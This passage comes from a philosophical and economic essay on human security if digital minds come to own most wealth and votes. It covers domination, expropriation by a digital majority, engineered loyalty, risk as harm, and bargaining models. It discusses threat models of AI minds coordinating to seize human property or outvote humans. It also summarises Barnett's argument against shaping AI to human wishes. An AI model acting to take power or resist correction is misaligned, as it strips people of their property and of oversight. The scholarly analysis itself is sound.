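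Copies also create a problem for a test that Simpson takes from Kolodny for whether a single agent has power over someone. The test is whether the agent would succeed in interfering if it decided to, with everyone else's will held fixed. By this test, one member of a mob usually has little power. But if a million copies run the same program on the same inputs, one of them can't change its mind while the others stay as they were. Such a population is more like one master with a million bodies than a million separate agents. The resemblance fades as the copies have different experiences, unless something keeps them acting alike.

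The law would also have less power over digital minds. Punishment deters people who fear for themselves, but Bostrom and Shulman expect that some groups of digital minds would willingly sacrifice members for a shared goal. To deter such a group, courts would have to threaten its goal or whoever created it. A group spread across several countries might survive anything one government did.

A varied digital population would be more like a modern city, full of rivals who all depend on the same rules. Whether its members form a latent team depends on what each expects the others to do when someone acts against a human. If a mind that tried to seize a human's land could expect the others to object, perhaps because they feared being next, humans would be about as safe as the runner in the park. If it could expect them to do nothing or join in, humans would be like the Black customer in the café.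 Minds that compete over other things could still side together against humans, since the white customers may well have been business rivals. Better coordination technology might not settle the matter either. Bostrom and Shulman note that it could help cartels defeat regulators but also help states control cartels.

Suppose digital firms buy from the fastest and cheapest sellers, who are never human, and bid up the price of land and energy until humans can afford little of either. Lovett and Pettit call buyers who move prices without a joint purpose a mere multitude. A multitude has no will for anyone to be subject to, so these firms would not dominate humans. If they organised a boycott of human sellers, they would become a team and would dominate those sellers, but only in the choices the boycott affected.

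Some socialists disagree. On William Clare Roberts's reading, Marx thought that market forces themselves dominate, because everyone has to do whatever is most profitable or go out of business. But this applies to digital minds at least as much as to humans. Shulman and Bostrom describe how competition could push the wages of digital minds down to the cost of running them, and cause older minds to be erased frequently to make room for more productive ones. If that is domination, both humans and digital minds suffer it, and it depends little on the human share of wealth. On Gädeke and Hasan's view, humans have a complaint of their own only if the market treats them as inferior parties, for example if courts refused to enforce contracts that a human had signed without a digital guardian.

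Simpson's test gives the same result whether digital minds are copies, competitors or traders, because it depends only on what they could do if they all chose to. It is therefore a poor guide to which digital population would be safest to live with. The idea of a latent team is more useful because it depends on facts that people could investigate and perhaps influence, such as how similar digital minds are and what they expect of each other.

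### Votes for minds that can multiply

Elections solve much of the coordination problem, because everybody knows when and where to act without first having to ask others whether they would join in. Digital minds that could never have organised a conspiracy could still vote to take human property.

Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle an enormous digital supermajority to political control, including over transfer payments and the property system. Such a majority could appear quickly. If a population of digital minds started with one and doubled every month, it would exceed eight billion after 33 months, provided that it could get the hardware. They conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds.

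Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. One way is to make the original share its vote with its copies, so that a mind with 999 copies has a thousandth of a vote, as does each copy. This removes the reward for copying, but it doesn't limit the voting power of a large population of digital minds that are not copies of each other. It also becomes less fair over time, because a copy that has lived separately for fifty years may disagree with the others about everything and still have only a thousandth of a vote.

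In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists how quickly the collective welfare capacity of digital minds, meaning their capacity to be benefited or harmed, might grow after the first one is created. The median estimates were that it would match the welfare capacity of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten.

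Total welfare capacity differs from the number of voters. The survey covered only minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, so a total capacity equal to that of a billion humans would mean about a billion such minds at most. There would be fewer if some had far greater capacities, but most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much within ten years.

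Caviola and Saad also asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and the median probability of any digital mind by that date was only 40%. A minority expected much slower growth, so even without those who answered "never", the mean was 89 years for a billion humans and 498 years for a trillion. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important. The survey is therefore weak evidence that humans will soon be outnumbered, but it suggests that there might be only a few years to adapt a constitution if digital minds arrive. Participants expected production of digital minds to be concentrated in a few countries, especially the United States and China, and a national electorate is much easier to outnumber than humanity.

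Humans with equal votes could become what democratic theorists call a persistent minority, a group that always loses. Thomas Christiano distinguishes this from the tyranny of the majority, since the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well. But because the minority always loses, it cannot correct the majority's mistakes about the minority's interests or shape a society in which it feels at home. For example, digital minds might vote to spend generously on virtual worlds for humans while humans kept asking for forests.

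Whether a digital majority can dominate depends less on its size than on how often its members vote the same way. If a trillion digital minds each voted as if by tossing a fair coin, the typical gap between the two sides would be about a million votes, the square root of a trillion, and eight billion humans voting together would decide every election. But if 50.5% of the digital minds preferred one side, their lead of ten billion votes would be too large for the humans to overturn, and copies that all voted identically would win by a landslide.

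Republicans such as Lovett and Pettit want citizens to have more than a vote. Citizens should also be able to challenge the government through the courts and similar channels and, as a backstop, to resist it if it breaks the democratic rules. Courts could help humans if the constitution forbade confiscation. Resistance would be harder, because it works only when protesters can expect many others to back them, and humans who were less than 1% of the population would need digital allies. Lovett and Pettit also worry about citizens too comfortable to care about constitutional abuses, which might describe very rich humans with no work to do. Simpson doubts that an equal say gives anyone control. If a gang attacks one of its own members, having had an equal say in the gang's decisions hardly helps the victim. A permanent human minority would need some protection that the majority could not remove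 on its own.

### Human power over digital minds

Giving humans that protection takes power away from digital minds. Humans could go much further and keep control of the police, the army and the hardware, which would let them pause, copy, rewrite or delete any digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, mistreat or murder digital minds inside a privately owned computer without anyone outside noticing. If those minds have interests that matter morally, this is the relation of master and slave again, however kind the humans are.

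Pettit accepts for the sake of argument that domination is bad only insofar as its victims are natural persons. Like Kolodny's similar restriction, this excludes collectives, but a digital mind with interests of its own is not a collective. If eight billion humans had unchecked power over a trillion such minds, the victims would outnumber the humans by 125 to one. Anyone who counts victims equally would have to consider this worse than the digital minds having unchecked power over the humans.

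The more likely problem at first may be that digital minds could become a majority without votes. Caviola and Saad's participants expected the public to underestimate the welfare capacity of digital minds. They thought moderate support for basic protection from harm might develop within a decade of the first digital mind, but support for full civil rights would remain limited.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds of equal moral status would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They suggest checking whether we would accept the same rule for humans in a similar situation. A limit on digital minds copying themselves to gain votes seems to pass this test, since we would want one if humans could clone themselves at will, but a rule that counted each human vote a thousand times simply because the voter was human would fail it.

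### Engineered loyalty

Humans might instead let digital minds have the power but design them to want human rights preserved, as in the protective supermajority that Shulman and Bostrom propose. They compare this with genetically engineering children to respect their elders, which many people would find objectionable, but they think the digital case may be better. An engineered child might have suppressed inclinations that conflict with the implanted one, while designers could perhaps give a digital mind a "light touch" loyalty that caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with its other activities.

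*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers a much more extreme design, in which AI systems about as intelligent as humans want only to serve, enjoy it, never have to do anything wrong and are free to leave. Bales argues that creating them would still impair the systems' autonomy, meaning appropriate self-government. Such a servant wants to cook only because some human wants to eat. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, she has at least some other desires. Bales thinks the servant lacks self-respect because it does not respond to the value of its own agency.

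Bales also objects to how the servant came to have its desires. On an account he takes from Alfred Mele, designers compel a mind to want something if they implant the desire so deeply that the mind can't get rid of it. Bales puts more weight on respect, and he thinks designers disrespect a mind when they direct all its desires toward satisfying their own.

Bales argues that creating a willing servant can be wrong even if the servant has a happy life and would not otherwise have existed, because an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. A couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child's life was better than no life at all. But he claims only that there is a strong reason not to create willing servants, which other reasons could outweigh. His argument also assumes that autonomy depends on a mind's relationships and history. Someone who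 thinks autonomy only requires a mind to endorse its own desires will see no problem with the servants.

The members of Shulman and Bostrom's loyal majority could write music, explore space and quarrel with each other, as long as they upheld the rights of humans, so they would not be such servants. Bales allows that a mind made to serve humans to some extent can still be autonomous if it has a wide range of other desires and can shed many of them. Humans can be autonomous even though they can't shed their desire for food.

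Human freedom still conflicts with the freedom of digital minds. By Pettit's standard for inner restraints, loyalty protects human freedom only if digital minds are unable to give it up. But on Mele's account, a loyalty they cannot give up is one their designers have compelled. The more securely it frees humans from depending on the goodwill of digital minds, the less free those minds are. Their loss might be small if the restraint were narrow. A mind that could not bring itself to confiscate human property but was otherwise free would lose far less than one that lived to serve.

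Choosing a mind's desires before it exists does not interfere with the choices of an existing agent, so it may be wrong without being domination in Pettit's sense. But if the designers keep the power to rewrite the mind whenever they like, they dominate it once it exists.

### Arrangements without a master

Schmidt's example of evenly matched gunslingers suggests that two sides of equal strength can still dominate each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the gunslingers depend on each other's will but don't dominate each other, because neither has a higher status. Even if MacRae is right, equal strength would be hard to maintain when one side can copy itself.

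Another possibility is an enforcer that belongs to neither side. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people without involving anyone's will, which he thinks human enforcers can never do. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce a permanent agreement, such as one protecting a minority. The two sides could build the bot together so that both understand it, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. Or the less sophisticated side could design the bot and the other side inspect it, but this works only if the less sophisticated side can build one that is good enough.

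Bostrom and Shulman think that many treaty bots would need at least human-level intelligence. A bot strong enough to restrain both sides of a treaty might also dominate them. It might also be a digital mind with interests of its own and no choice about its work, which would make it similar to Bales's willing servant.

Shared institutions seem more promising. Bostrom and Shulman want several stakeholders to jointly supervise and control any autonomous police or military forces. Suppose neither humans nor digital minds could command these forces alone, changes to basic rights needed the consent of both, anyone could go to court, and nobody could delete or rewrite a mind at will. On Lovett and Pettit's view, neither side would then dominate the other, so long as those running the institutions were not a latent team. A joint police force staffed by copies of a single mind would fail this condition,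 even with a carefully drafted charter.

On Gädeke and Hasan's view, the rules must also not rank one kind of mind above another. A rule that protected every small minority from confiscation, including digital minorities, could meet this condition more easily than a permanent privilege for humans could. No arrangement would pass Simpson's test, because everyone involved could still decide together to abolish it. Simpson would rely on their civic virtue, and digital minds might have more of it than humans.

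None of these conditions requires humans to own a particular share of the world. But humans would have to inspect code, staff courts and notice cheating by digital minds, and that work gets harder the more capable those minds are. A human population a hundred times richer than today's could still fall behind if digital minds had a million times as much to spend on hiding things.

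## Whether exposure to a later loss is a harm now

Humans whose share of resources shrank might still keep everything they own. Most people would say that a householder who is never robbed has lost nothing, even if robbing her would have been easy. If that is right, a small share lowers human welfare only when somebody takes something or when people fear that somebody will. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether exposure to a loss can be a harm even if the loss never comes and nobody worries about it.

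### Worse off than what?

On comparative accounts of harm, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, discusses two tests for this from the work of the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. The counterfactual test compares people's condition with how it would have been without the event, and the historical test compares it with how it was before. Feinberg preferred the counterfactual test, but Perry prefers the historical one. In one of his examples, two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. By the counterfactual test, whoever started the first fire did not harm the owner, because the second would have burned the house anyway. In another, a careless taxi driver crashes and breaks a passenger's leg, so the passenger misses a flight on which everyone dies. The counterfactual test implies that the driver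 did not harm the passenger, but common sense and the historical test imply that the driver did.

Exposure to a later loss is not a harm by either test if we count only what people have. In the earlier growth example, human wealth rises every year. If a digital majority could confiscate it but never does, humans end the century with the same wealth they would have had if confiscation had been impossible. Exposure can be a harm now only if we also count safety from loss as something that can get better or worse. Humans in the example start with 99% of everything and end with about 1%, so they have probably become less safe, and could then be worse off by both tests.

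The law mostly sides with the householder's common sense. Negligence law gives no redress to people whom somebody carelessly exposed to a danger that came to nothing, a rule that Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, challenge. (This is a different Perry.)

### Whether risk itself harms

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing such a risk on them lowers their welfare, whatever happens afterwards. Her argument relies on the claims that people prefer, other things being equal, not to face a chance of harm, and that frustrating this preference makes them worse off.

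Treating risk as a separate harm may count the same loss twice. Suppose a digital government has a 60% chance of confiscating Anna's farm and a 20% chance of confiscating Ben's, which is worth just as much, and it takes both. If risk is a separate harm, Anna has suffered more than Ben, although each has lost one farm. Finkelstein answers that the loss absorbs the harm of the risk when it occurs, and Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, agrees, comparing the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Anna and Ben then suffer equal harm in total, but it seems odd that the confiscation itself harms Ben more. If each farm is worth 100 and each risk is as bad as the expected loss, the risk had already harmed Anna by 60 and Ben by 20, so the confiscation adds 40 to her harm and 80 to his.

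Perry denies that risk is a harm. People have core interests, such as life, health and some kinds of property. They therefore also have a second-order interest in others neither trying to injure them nor putting them at risk. His "strong intuition" is that only setbacks to core interests are harms. People can still have a right that others respect their second-order interests, because this usually protects the core ones. He thinks trespass, for example, violates a right but can be harmless. On this view, a digital majority that gave itself the power to confiscate human property might violate humans' rights immediately, but it would harm nobody until it used the power.

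Placani replies that Perry simply assumes that risks do not damage core interests. She thinks some risks damage a core interest in dignity. If a woman aims a gun at her mother and a passing car blocks the shot, her daughter has treated her as a target even if the mother never finds out. Placani defends this claim only for risks imposed without consent and with intent to harm, though she allows that reckless or negligent risks may sometimes damage dignity too. Her account would clearly cover a digital faction that plotted to seize human land, but not digital minds that grew rich by building factories.

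John Oberdiek's view applies more easily to them, since it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. If somebody lays a trap on a path, walking there is no longer a safe option, even if nobody goes that way or knows about the trap. Oberdiek thinks that people need a sufficient range of safe options to live autonomously, so a risk that removes such options harms them. Placani objects that this overlooks what is wrong with the worst cases. Someone who shoots at you and misses has made it unsafe to step to the left, but that isn't your main complaint. Shooting at a patient in a coma still matters, even though she loses no options.

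These are good objections to a general theory of risk, but they are weaker when applied to property. A family living under a digital majority might be unable to plant a forest for their great-grandchildren and be confident that the family would keep it. A human newspaper owner might be unable to oppose the government without risking the newspaper. Whether that counts as a setback to autonomy depends on how large the risk is and what else these people can safely do. People a hundred times richer than people today would have many other options.

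Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that none of these accounts succeeds. He first considers risk as a matter of belief. Beth loads a revolver with a single blank, which she believes is a live bullet. She points the gun at Adam, who doesn't notice, and pulls the trigger. She has wronged him, but the risk existed only in her mind, and her belief can't set back his interests.

Rowe tests whether objective risk is a harm by imagining a lottery machine with twenty balls that fires a gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so at some particular time. That time would have to be while the balls are spinning, because there is no risk before the machine starts and the matter is settled once a ball has come out. But a guardian of Adam's interests who learned from a perfect predictor that 13 will not come up would pay nothing to stop the spinning machine.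 If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian should be willing to pay something.

In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson responds by redefining the objective probability of an event as the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would have in it if they knew as many of the relevant facts as anyone could. The facts then determine the probability, just as they determine the temperature, whether or not anybody has measured it. A woman who lives for decades with an undiagnosed heart condition that severe stress could have made fatal is less safe than other people, even if the stress never comes. If perfect prediction is possible and number 13 will not come up, Adam was never at risk, so Rowe's example proves nothing.

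This preserves the claim that risk can harm, but the claim may apply to few risks. If the best possible reasoner could foresee everything, a loss that never comes was never a risk in Stefánsson's sense. Risk can harm only where even that reasoner would be uncertain. This might matter in practice with digital minds, since somebody could copy one and run the copy through a simulated century to see whether it stayed loyal to humans. If it did, that would be evidence that humans were safer with that mind than they had feared, though a trillion minds reacting to one another would be much harder to test.

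### Security as part of being well off

In *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit treat security as part of how well a person's life is going, whereas the debate so far treats risk as a possible addition to a life that is otherwise going well. They start from the capability theory of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, for example to be healthy or have a home. They call these achievements functionings and argue that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". They support this partly with interviews. On this view, a tenant whom the landlord could evict next week is worse off than a neighbour in an identical flat with a long lease.

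Wolff and de-Shalit argue in *On Fertile Functionings* that security matters both because people want to be able to keep what they have over time and because they want to be free from worry about losing it. Any theory of harm can count worry as a harm. Being able to keep something is different, because the tenant with the short lease lacks that ability even if the landlord never evicts her and she never thinks about it.

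Wolff and de-Shalit also describe corrosive disadvantages, which increase other disadvantages (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Insecure property could be corrosive if humans needed it to pay for lawyers, independent news or a defence against fraud, because losing some of it would make the rest harder to protect.

On this account, though, people need their functionings to be secure, rather than their wealth. Someone a hundred times richer than people are today could lose 90% of her wealth and still be ten times richer than they are. If she could count on keeping a home, good health and the company of her friends, she might be more secure than almost anybody now alive, even if a digital majority could take most of her shares. A small human share is therefore harmful on this account mainly where confiscation could take everything, or where humans could lose access to land, energy or medicine.

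Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) offers another reason to value security. He argues that some goods require people to receive a benefit reliably, both in actual circumstances and in others that might have arisen. A companion who would have left you for more amusing company may have helped you a great deal, but he was not really a friend. Respect also has to last when other people's desires change. By this standard, digital minds that leave human land alone because they have no use for it benefit humans without respecting them. They would also be showing respect if they would leave the land alone even when they badly wanted it.

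Jonathan Herington doubts that any of this shows that unknown, unrealised risks reduce well-being. *The Contribution of Security to Well-being* considers whether they might do so by frustrating a desire to be secure, by depriving people of robust goods like Pettit's, or by making it harder to plan, and rejects all three. Believing that one is safe seems to be enough for planning. A woman who wrongly thinks her savings are secure can plan her retirement as carefully as someone whose savings really are, and if she never loses them, her plan will work equally well. But Herington has also defended the view that merely being at risk of losing access to basic goods lowers a person's well-being. *Security and Distribution, or Should You Care about Merely Possible Losses?* (Mintz-Woo 2019) challenges that view.

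Herington's point about planning applies only to people who don't know about the danger, and most humans who owned 0.01% of the world would know about it. ISRF's *Living in Anticipation* (2022), an essay on insecurity, describes how the threat of deportation can affect where people live, what work they take, how they treat their children and when they leave the house. They lose what it calls "insulated agency", the ability to make a choice for reasons relevant to that choice. Similarly, a human deciding whether to join a religion or a political party might first have to consider how the digital majority would react. People can lose this agency without losing any property. Other studies measure the effects of insecurity on people's health and work.

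The weaker version of the claim that insecurity is bad in itself is that people who know they are exposed live worse lives even if nothing happens, and this is hard to deny. The stronger version is that exposure harms even people who never notice it. This depends on treating safety as a core interest, and neither side has a decisive argument about whether to do so.

### Possibility and probability

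Philosophers have a similar disagreement about whether unused power reduces freedom. Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson hold that a person with power over others reduces their freedom only in proportion to how likely he is to use it. On their view, if a neighbour could stop a woman from doing anything she chose, but there is only a 1% chance that he would, she has lost about 1% of her freedom. Republican theorists think this view is wrong about slavery, because a slave is unfree even if his master is unlikely to interfere with him.

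Carter and Kramer's reply is better than it may seem, because they look at combinations of actions as well as single ones. A slave may be very likely to go unpunished for speaking his mind if he also flatters his master, but very unlikely to if he doesn't. He has then lost the option of speaking his mind *without* flattering anyone, because interference would be so probable. Most real slaves and subjects have had to do something like this to stay safe, so the probability view can explain most of what was wrong with their position.

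The two sides disagree about power that its holder is very unlikely to use, however the weaker party behaves. Suppose a digital majority would almost certainly leave humans alone even if they were rude to it, voted against it and taught their children to despise it. Carter and Kramer would call these humans almost entirely free, but republicans would not.

Ian Shapiro gives an example that supports the probability view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everybody knows that he attacks only the black children. If domination depends only on what the bully is able to do, he dominates all the smaller children equally, though the black children have far more to fear. A republican can answer that he dominates all of them and does the black children a further wrong. That seems right, but a republican who says this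 concedes that much of what makes life under a bully bad depends on whom he is likely to attack.

Probability seems to be the better guide to welfare, even if republicans are right about freedom. It would be strange to say that a one in a trillion chance of confiscation makes people's lives much worse.

The probability view may be less comforting than it sounds, because small chances add up. If a digital majority has a one in a thousand chance each year of turning on human owners, an owner has a 95% chance of keeping her property for 50 years, but a family has only a 37% chance of keeping its land for a thousand. The longer people plan for, the less difference there is between what the powerful could do and what they will probably do at some point.

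### Upheavals in a fast society

Small chances would add up much sooner in a fast digital society. The earlier example of 800 upheavals in one human life assumed a society a thousand times faster than ours, but milder figures are alarming too. If large expropriations come once every 200 years of a society's own experience, and the society runs 100 times faster than humans do, a person with 50 years left to live can expect

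50 × 100 / 200 = 25

of them. At the ordinary human pace the same person could expect a quarter of one, and would have about a 78% chance of seeing none at all, if such events happen independently and at a steady rate. With 25 expected, the chance of seeing none is about one in 70 billion.

An expropriation might not affect every owner, or any humans at all, but someone with a 90% chance of escaping each of the 25 would have only a 7% chance of escaping them all.

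The calculation assumes that the rate of expropriation rises in proportion to speed. This is plausible for causes that depend on thinking and talking. Digital minds could form parties, fall out, invent ideologies and plan coups at their own pace, and a political crisis that lasted a year for them would take less than four days of human time, perhaps ending before humans had agreed on a response. Other causes would speed up much less, such as failed harvests, epidemics, and anything that requires armies to move or factories to build things. If a tenth of the causes became 100 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the person with 50 years left could expect 2.7 expropriations instead of 25.

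Digital minds might also change how many upheavals occur per year of their own experience. They need not grow old and die, so there might be fewer struggles over succession. But Bostrom and Shulman point out that attackers who hack or replace a digital population can keep the hardware running for themselves, whereas massacring a human population destroys most of what the country produces. That makes conquest more tempting. They conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". In this example, for humans to be as safe as they would be with one expropriation every 200 years at the ordinary pace, the digital society could have only one per 20,000 years of its own experience.

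If expropriation were even roughly as frequent as the calculation suggests, people exposed to it would almost certainly lose their property, and it would hardly matter whether exposure is a harm in itself. That question matters most in a society that has already made expropriation very rare.

### A neighbour who grows stronger

Even if insecurity is a harm, it may be one that nobody inflicted. When digital minds grow rich by making things, they take nothing from humans. Similarly, a farmer is no poorer when her neighbour has a good harvest, and it would be odd for her to claim that he had harmed her.

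Suppose the farmer has a fence that keeps out everyone in the village. She could become less secure because her neighbour cuts the fence, or because he buys a tractor that could break through it, even if he never drives it through. In a different case, the fence was never strong enough, and the neighbour has spare timber but doesn't offer her any.

Cutting the fence removes a protection she had. A digital majority would do something similar if it repealed the laws that protected human property or closed the courts that enforced them. Removing such protections harms people if any change in security does. Perry would say that repealing the laws harms nobody until someone takes advantage of their absence, but even he could agree that the repeal violates a right.

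The tractor case is more difficult. The farmer is less safe than she was and less safe than she would have been if her neighbour had not bought the tractor, so her security is worse on both comparative tests. The neighbour did nothing wrong, but Perry argues convincingly that people can harm others without being at fault or violating anyone's rights. Anyone who counts security as a core interest therefore has to accept that innocent growth can harm people. For example, if everyone else in a town buys a heavier car, somebody who keeps her small one is more likely to die in a crash. She is worse off in a way that matters, even though none of the buyers meant to harm her.

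The driver can't reasonably demand that others stay poor or drive small cars for ever, but she might demand that they accept speed limits. The farmer might likewise demand that her neighbour answer to a court that can enforce its rulings against people with tractors. Such demands are stronger when meeting them places little burden on the other side. Digital minds that owned 99.99% of the world could probably afford a court that protected the owners of the rest.

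The neighbour who keeps his timber has only failed to help. As Perry notes, counterfactual tests can't distinguish this from harming, because in both cases the farmer is worse off than if the neighbour had acted differently. The historical test can, since his inaction leaves her where she was. Feinberg thought failing to help can sometimes be a harm. He argued that a doctor who negligently does less for a patient than she should have harms him, even if he gets better. But this argument compares what the doctor did with what she had a duty to do. By the same reasoning, digital minds that fail to protect humans harm them only if they owe humans protection. They might owe it because they promised it, because they run the state, or because their own growth made the old protection useless. The neighbour with the tractor similarly has more reason than a passing stranger to help with the fence.

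A falling human share is mostly like the tractor case. In the growth example, nobody repeals any laws, but after a century the courts that humans can fund must deal with owners who hold about 99% of all wealth. It is hard to say who has harmed whom, because if a trillion digital minds each become slightly richer, no single one makes a noticeable difference. Humans may also have built the first of these minds and agreed to let them own property, and consent can keep a risk from wronging the people who consented to it.

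Humans born later will not have agreed to anything. But somebody born when humans already own 0.01% of the world was never any safer, so by the historical test the decline did not harm her. Perry accepts a similar result for illnesses that people have from birth. He thinks they deserve as much concern as illnesses that people catch later, but he does not think this makes them harms. If he is right, the decline harms at most the people who live through it. Their descendants' insecurity would be a bad condition and a reason to help them, but nobody would have taken their security away.

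### Whether a peaceful decline is bad

Matthew Barnett argues that it would not necessarily be bad for humans to lose most of their influence. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which the human share of wealth, power and prestige becomes very small but AI systems do not rob people, take away their rights or make the planet uninhabitable. Individual humans might do very well in such a world, as many aristocrats did after industry overtook land as a source of wealth.

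Barnett's main argument is moral. Parents let their children become free and sometimes very powerful adults. If an AI system had the mental capacities that entitle adults to their freedom, he thinks it would be unjust to deny it the same freedom merely because it was made of different material. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child solely to serve them, and who brainwash it if it develops a harmless wish of its own, such as collecting paperclips. Most people would find this horrifying, but he thinks much work on aligning AI with human wishes proposes something similar.

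People often reply that children grow up to want worthwhile things, while AI systems might want something pointless or have no experiences. Barnett expects advanced systems to have rich and varied preferences, and he is inclined to think that preferences matter morally even without pleasure or pain. He expects AI systems that can pursue their goals legally to have less reason to rebel than systems that humans treat as property. He still wants humans to grant these freedoms gradually, because people know much less about how AI systems will behave than about how children turn out.

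If Barnett is right, preventing human insecurity could do serious moral harm. Forbidding digital minds to own anything could perhaps keep humans safe, but it would harm the digital minds. Exposure to loss, without any actual loss, would have to be a very serious harm to humans to justify such a ban.

But his argument does not show that humans would be secure, because he defines the peaceful case as one in which AI systems do not later turn on humans. He can show at most that a small share is acceptable when human rights last. His reason to expect those rights to last is that AI systems with legal freedoms have less to gain from violence. That reason weakens if AI systems become so strong that they would lose almost nothing by taking human property.

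Barnett's comparison with children can be taken further. Every generation grows old among younger people who are stronger and, in many countries, more numerous, and who could stop paying its pensions. Few people think the young harm the old in this way, perhaps partly because the young expect to grow old themselves and want pensions to last until then. Digital minds will never be elderly humans, but they may expect newer and faster minds to overtake them. Those that do would have a similar reason to protect owners who have fallen behind.

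## What bargaining models say about human leverage

Digital minds might protect human owners because they expect to fall behind one day too, but humans would be safer if they also had something to bargain with. Leverage is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do, if they fail to agree. People who argue that a small share makes later loss more likely assume that leverage shrinks with the share. Bargaining models help test this assumption because they separate what each party owns from what it could do to the other.

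### Dividing a hundred

Suppose two parties can divide 100 units of wealth only if they agree on how, and they share the gain from agreeing equally. The disagreement point is what each would get without a deal. If each would get 20, a deal creates 60 more, so each adds 30 and ends up with 50. If one would instead get 5 and the other 60, a deal creates only 35 more. Each adds 17.5, and the split is 22.5 to 77.5. The weaker party now gets less than half of what it got before, even though it has done nothing differently.

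Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived this rule from conditions on what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would accept. No other available deal should be better for both, parties in identical positions should gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen anyway should not change the deal. The deal that meets these conditions maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the second example that product is 17.5 × 17.5, or about 306, while a 30 to 70 split would give only 25 × 10, or 250. Later economists added weights for unequal bargaining power. If the stronger party had four times as much bargaining power, it would take 28 of the extra 35, and the weaker party would have 12 in total.

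This rule doesn't include either party's wealth, but wealth can affect the split by changing how willing a party is to risk getting no deal. Suppose neither party gets anything without a deal, and one party's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, while the other values every unit equally. If the first party starts with 1 unit, it gets about 23 of the 100, because it is reluctant to risk leaving with nothing. If it starts with 1,000 units, it gets about 49. It bargains better because it owns more, whatever fraction of the world's wealth that is. Humans a hundred times richer than people are today would have this advantage even if their share were tiny.

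Nash at first assumed that neither party could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to bargains that involve threats. A threat can make a party's fallback worse than its situation before the two sides met. Suppose each party had 20 on its own, but the stronger one can now secure 70 for itself and leave the other with nothing if they don't agree. They settle on 85 for the stronger party and 15 for the weaker. Both prefer this to a breakdown, but the weaker party ends up with less than the 20 it started with, even though no force was used.

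The kind of fallback each party has also matters. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes bargaining as an exchange of offers in which the parties lose by delaying. An opportunity to leave changes the deal only if it is better than what a party would get by staying. Suppose the 5 and the 60 were opportunities of this kind and both parties were equally patient. If neither could leave, each would get about 50. The weaker party's threat to leave for 5 would not be believable, but the stronger party would need 60 to stay, so the split would be about 40 to 60.

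Wages offer some evidence that fallbacks can matter less than the simple rule implies. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2018) studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. The usual bargaining model predicts that wages rise by 24 to 48 cents when benefits rise by a dollar. They rose by less than one cent, and the study ruled out a rise of more than three cents. This makes sense if few workers would leave their jobs to live on benefits. But the employers in the study still needed workers, so the result gives little reassurance about people whom nobody needs.

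### A model of humans and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses bargaining theory to examine the hope that humans and AI will keep benefiting from their relationship because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners a mutualism. In the model, a relationship counts as a mutualism if each side is better off than it would be without the other, which for humans means better off than before AI.

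Mohseni treats all humans as one party and all AI systems in use as the other. He assumes that AI systems act as if they have goals, whether or not they have experiences. The two parties divide one unit of resources, and the outcome depends on the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The share of resources that humans get |
| *s* | How productive resources are in human hands, where 1 is the level before AI |
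| *κ* | The AI's capability: how much it achieves for its own goal with each unit of resources |
| *θ* | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help |
| *m* | The share humans need in order to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| *δ* | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| *γ* | The cost to the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
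| *p* | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | The AI's alignment: the weight it puts on the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

The human payoff is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are in human hands compared with before AI. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off. Before AI, humans had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. To reach the same payoff with AI, they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources 1,000 times as productive in human hands, humans need only 0.1% of them to be as well off as before.

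The AI produces *κ*(1 − *x*) for its own goal if humans get at least *m*, and only *θ* times as much if they get less. Its total payoff weights this output by 1 − *α* and the human payoff by *α*. An AI with zero alignment (*α* = 0) shares resources only to get something in return or to avoid a loss.

### What exchange can achieve

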